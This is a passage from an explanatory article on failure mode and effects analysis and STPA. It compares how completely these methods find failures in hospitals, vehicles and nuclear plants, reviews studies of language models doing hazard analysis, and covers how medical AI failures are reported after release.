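Hospitals also use FMEA to examine their own procedures, and some have compared the results with what later went wrong. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two teams from two large hospitals in the same English health trust. The teams separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

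The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish: they tag one catch, release it and see how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If the first team finds $n_1$ failures, the second finds $n_2$ and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{50 \times 50}{17} \approx 147$$

The two teams found 83 different failures between them, so this estimate implies that about 64 were on neither list. The estimate assumes that all failures are equally easy to think of. In practice some are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But if the teams sometimes described the same failure in different words, the real overlap was larger than 17 and the estimate is too high.

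Shebl and colleagues also checked the lists against the trust's incident reports from 2006 to 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. The teams may have focused on how each step could go wrong and overlooked the possibility that it would not happen at all. An STPA team checks for that possibility first when it examines each command.

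*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes how a team of seven listed 36 failure modes in radiotherapy for lung cancer, using about 30 hours of staff time. The researchers then checked the list against 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years, and it did not cover 13 of them. Six of the 13 were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and only one was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable. The hospital added four failure modes to its list as a result.

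So the lists covered 59% of the reported incidents in one study and 66% in the other. Their coverage of all failures could be higher or lower, because staff reported the incidents voluntarily and may have left out whole types of failure. Both studies also concern hospital procedures, in which people carry out most of the steps. An FMEA of a pressure sensor might be more complete, since a sensor has fewer ways to fail than a hospital procedure.

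The ratings were less reliable than the lists. In the radiotherapy study, team members initially disagreed by more than five points on at least one rating for half of the first 34 failure modes. The antibiotic teams expected most of the listed failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year.

Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the ratings at all. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, probability and detectability give a risk priority number of 192, and so do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. Multiplication can also rank a catastrophic failure that almost never happens, with a score of 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, below a minor nuisance that happens every week.

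### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison they know of. Their *STPA Handbook* gives few details of these comparisons, and they developed the method themselves.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes, and found a more even result. They identified 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. In their detailed comparison, 11 of the STPA hazards had no match in the FMEA, and eight of the FMEA hazards had no match in STPA. (Their summary gives nine instead of 11, apparently because two broad STPA hazards each matched two narrower ones.) One hazard they found only with STPA was unwanted braking after a false collision signal.

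STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or corrupted messages between components. Neither method found any hazards caused by human error, perhaps because the system needs little input from the driver. Sulaman and colleagues had no record of later failures to compare with their lists, so their study shows that the methods differ but not which one missed more important hazards.

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants using STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those using FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. A company with a fixed budget might therefore have to choose between a more thorough analysis of a few components and a quicker analysis of many.

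The most relevant test for unmodelled failures is a blind one, in which analysts study a system without knowing what went wrong with it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, sponsored one on a pump that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor. A controller adjusts the speed of the pump's steam turbine by opening and closing a valve. In a real event, the system had malfunctioned although no component had failed. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the study as a test of whether several methods could identify the accident. According to Idaho National Laboratory, EPRI compared methods including FMEA, STPA and HAZOP. In HAZOP, a team considers deviations such as "too much", "too little" or "too late" at each point in a process.

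Thomas (2018) reports in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* that the analysts identified the problem using STPA. They found that the controller could command the valve to open further when the turbine was already spinning too fast. One possible cause was a signal that enabled the controller at the wrong time. Another was a flow sensor that worked correctly while the actual flow was outside its range. An FMEA of the sensor might omit this cause because the sensor has not failed.

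This is good evidence that STPA can find a failure the analysts have not been told about, but it is only one event, and Thomas is one of the method's developers. He does not say in his presentation how many other hazards the analysts listed, so readers cannot tell how much work it would have taken to pick out the one that happened. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, states that STPA "can be more effective" than traditional methods for hazards with systemic causes.

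### Language models as analysts

Filling in these tables takes many hours, but a language model can draft one in minutes. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, concludes that language models speed up the writing and can suggest new failures. It also finds that the models rate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, and says that people need to check the results.

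Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested language models on parts of an STPA, compared the results with analyses by engineers and researchers, and reported a high degree of accuracy. But agreement with existing analyses is a poor measure of whether a model can find what they missed, because a model with the same omissions would also score well.

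The largest test comes from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments from real engineering projects and gave 1,000 of them to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. Every case concerns the same malfunction, in which the car accelerates or applies torque when it should not, but circumstances such as the road, the weather, the speed and the people nearby vary. Each model had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These three ratings determine the safety class, which runs from "no special measures" through A to D.

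The models were very good at listing who was at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1, but poor at describing how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular situation, where the best score was 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the models leaving out important context. For example, a model might describe a collision without mentioning that the car was on a wet slope.

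The models also assigned safety classes poorly. The best macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, was 0.261 out of 1. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, they wrongly put 41.0% of the cases that belonged in classes A to C under "no special measures", up from 14.9% without written reasoning. This mistake is more serious than rating a hazard too highly, because a hazard wrongly placed there may get no further safety work.

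Wu and colleagues told the models which malfunction to consider, so the benchmark tests how a model responds to a failure someone else has already thought of, not whether it can discover a new one.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) tested a language model that wrote reports on engine faults. The model covered 34% of the chains of cause and effect in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on its own, and 71% when it was given knowledge from the FMEA. Because the FMEA was also the answer key, the improvement shows that the model could use a list of failures, but not that it could extend one. The model's false statements mostly cited sensor channels that were not among the results it was supposed to explain.

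Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested whether language models recognise hazards that arise only from a combination of readings. For example, smoke, heat and carbon monoxide might all be unusually high, but each still below its own alarm limit. In such cases, five models consistently failed to give a precautionary warning, although they recognised nearly every case in which a single sensor had passed its limit. The models were older or smaller ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so current models might do better. Engineers doing a part-by-part FMEA can similarly find every component acceptable and still miss a dangerous combination.

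The analysis software can introduce its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The paper identifies ways the tool could produce a misleading report, such as by sending it out before anyone has resolved the validation errors or by analysing a system description that someone has tampered with.

### Can past reports suggest new failures?

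A language model trained on thousands of incident reports can combine details from several of them to suggest a failure that none describes. One report might describe water freezing inside a sensor after maintenance staff washed an aircraft. Another might describe a computer that rejects any of three sensors that disagrees with the other two. Together, these details suggest the failure on XL Airways Flight 888T, in which two sensors froze and the computer rejected the working one.

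HaGen, a system described in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), uses language models to generate hazard scenarios from reports that people who work in aviation submit to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. It gives the supporting evidence for each scenario so that an analyst can check it. The researchers evaluated HaGen on held-out reports and found that the choice of model and the wording of the instructions materially affected how valid and realistic the scenarios were. They present it as an aid for experts, not a way to predict how likely an event is.

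Held-out reports are a limited test of whether a system can find new types of failure, because most of them probably describe the same kinds of event as the reports it has already used. In a harder test, researchers could take a model whose training data ended before a certain accident, give it the design documents from that period, and see whether it listed the failure. They would have to decide in advance how specific a correct answer must be, since "the sensor gives a false reading" would match almost any accident in which a sensor failed. They would also have to count the false entries, because a list of 10,000 hazards might well include the right one, but an engineer would need about 1,700 hours to review it at ten minutes per hazard.

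Some failures have causes that appear in no incident report. Before the late 1970s, alpha particles from chip packaging were one such cause. A model could have suggested it only by combining what physicists knew about radioactivity with what engineers knew about memory chips. Language models are trained on physics texts as well as incident reports, so they could in principle make such connections, but none of these studies provides good evidence that they can do so reliably.

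### Learning from failures after release

Some failures will appear only in use, so organisations need a way to add them to their lists. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes how one radiotherapy department tried this. Safety officers investigated each incident that staff reported and told their colleagues what they had learned. One officer also checked reports of new issues against the existing FMEA and linked each report to its failure mode if that was already listed. A missing failure mode was a candidate for the risk assessment if it could lead to unintended radiation exposure.

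Developers of a diagnostic model could add a newly confirmed case to the training data or the test data. If there are too few patients for both, testing the current model on them first at least shows how it handles such cases now. After any retraining, developers also need to repeat the old tests.

Manufacturers of medical devices, which include much diagnostic software, must legally report harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees this reporting in the United States, and the Medical Device Regulation has governed it in the European Union since May 2021. The main deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of the event.

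| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury or decline in health | 30 days | 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 |
| Urgent threat to public health | 5 working days | 2 days |

American manufacturers must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to collect feedback and handle complaints. European manufacturers must actively gather data on how their devices perform, and for the higher-risk classes they must update a safety report at least once a year. The EU's AI Act contains further monitoring duties, but these do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

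The FDA also lets a manufacturer agree a plan for future changes when it first seeks authorisation, and then retrain its model within that plan without a new application each time. Adding a disease that the model did not cover would probably change the model's intended use, so the change would usually need a separate review.

### Errors that nobody reports

These duties start when someone notices a problem, but staff often don't report the problems they notice. *Incident Reporting System in an Italian University Hospital* counted 200 reports in the first three years of a new system, at a hospital with over 50,000 stays a year. That is about one report for every 750 stays, and one would expect far more errors than that in a large hospital.

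A missed rare disease is harder to notice than most errors. Suppose a model diagnoses a harmless condition in 100 patients whose actual disease was missing from its training data. Half of them get the right diagnosis within five years. For one in five of those, a doctor checks the model's original diagnosis, and half of these doctors report the mistake. The manufacturer receives five reports in five years, perhaps from five hospitals using three versions of the software, so each looks like an isolated error.

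Even then, the manufacturer may not regard the mistake as a malfunction. If the instructions state that a skin model does not detect Merkel cell carcinoma, the model has arguably worked as specified when it labels a Merkel tumour as a cyst. As with the drone in a steep turn, a patient can be harmed even though no component has failed.

False alarms are much easier to discover than missed diseases. If a model wrongly suspects cancer, a biopsy usually shows the mistake within weeks. A developer who retrains the model on reported errors may therefore have many examples of false alarms and few of missed diseases. The retrained model could appear to have improved because it raises fewer alarms, while missing more patients with rare diseases.

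When a specialist centre or cancer registry confirms a rare disease, the hospital can check the model's output for that patient's earlier scans. This takes far less work than re-examining a random sample of the patients whom the model cleared. If one in 100,000 of them has the missed disease, specialists would have to re-examine about 100,000 patients to find one case. The hospital needs to have kept the model's original output and a record of which version produced it, and the method finds only patients who eventually got the right diagnosis.
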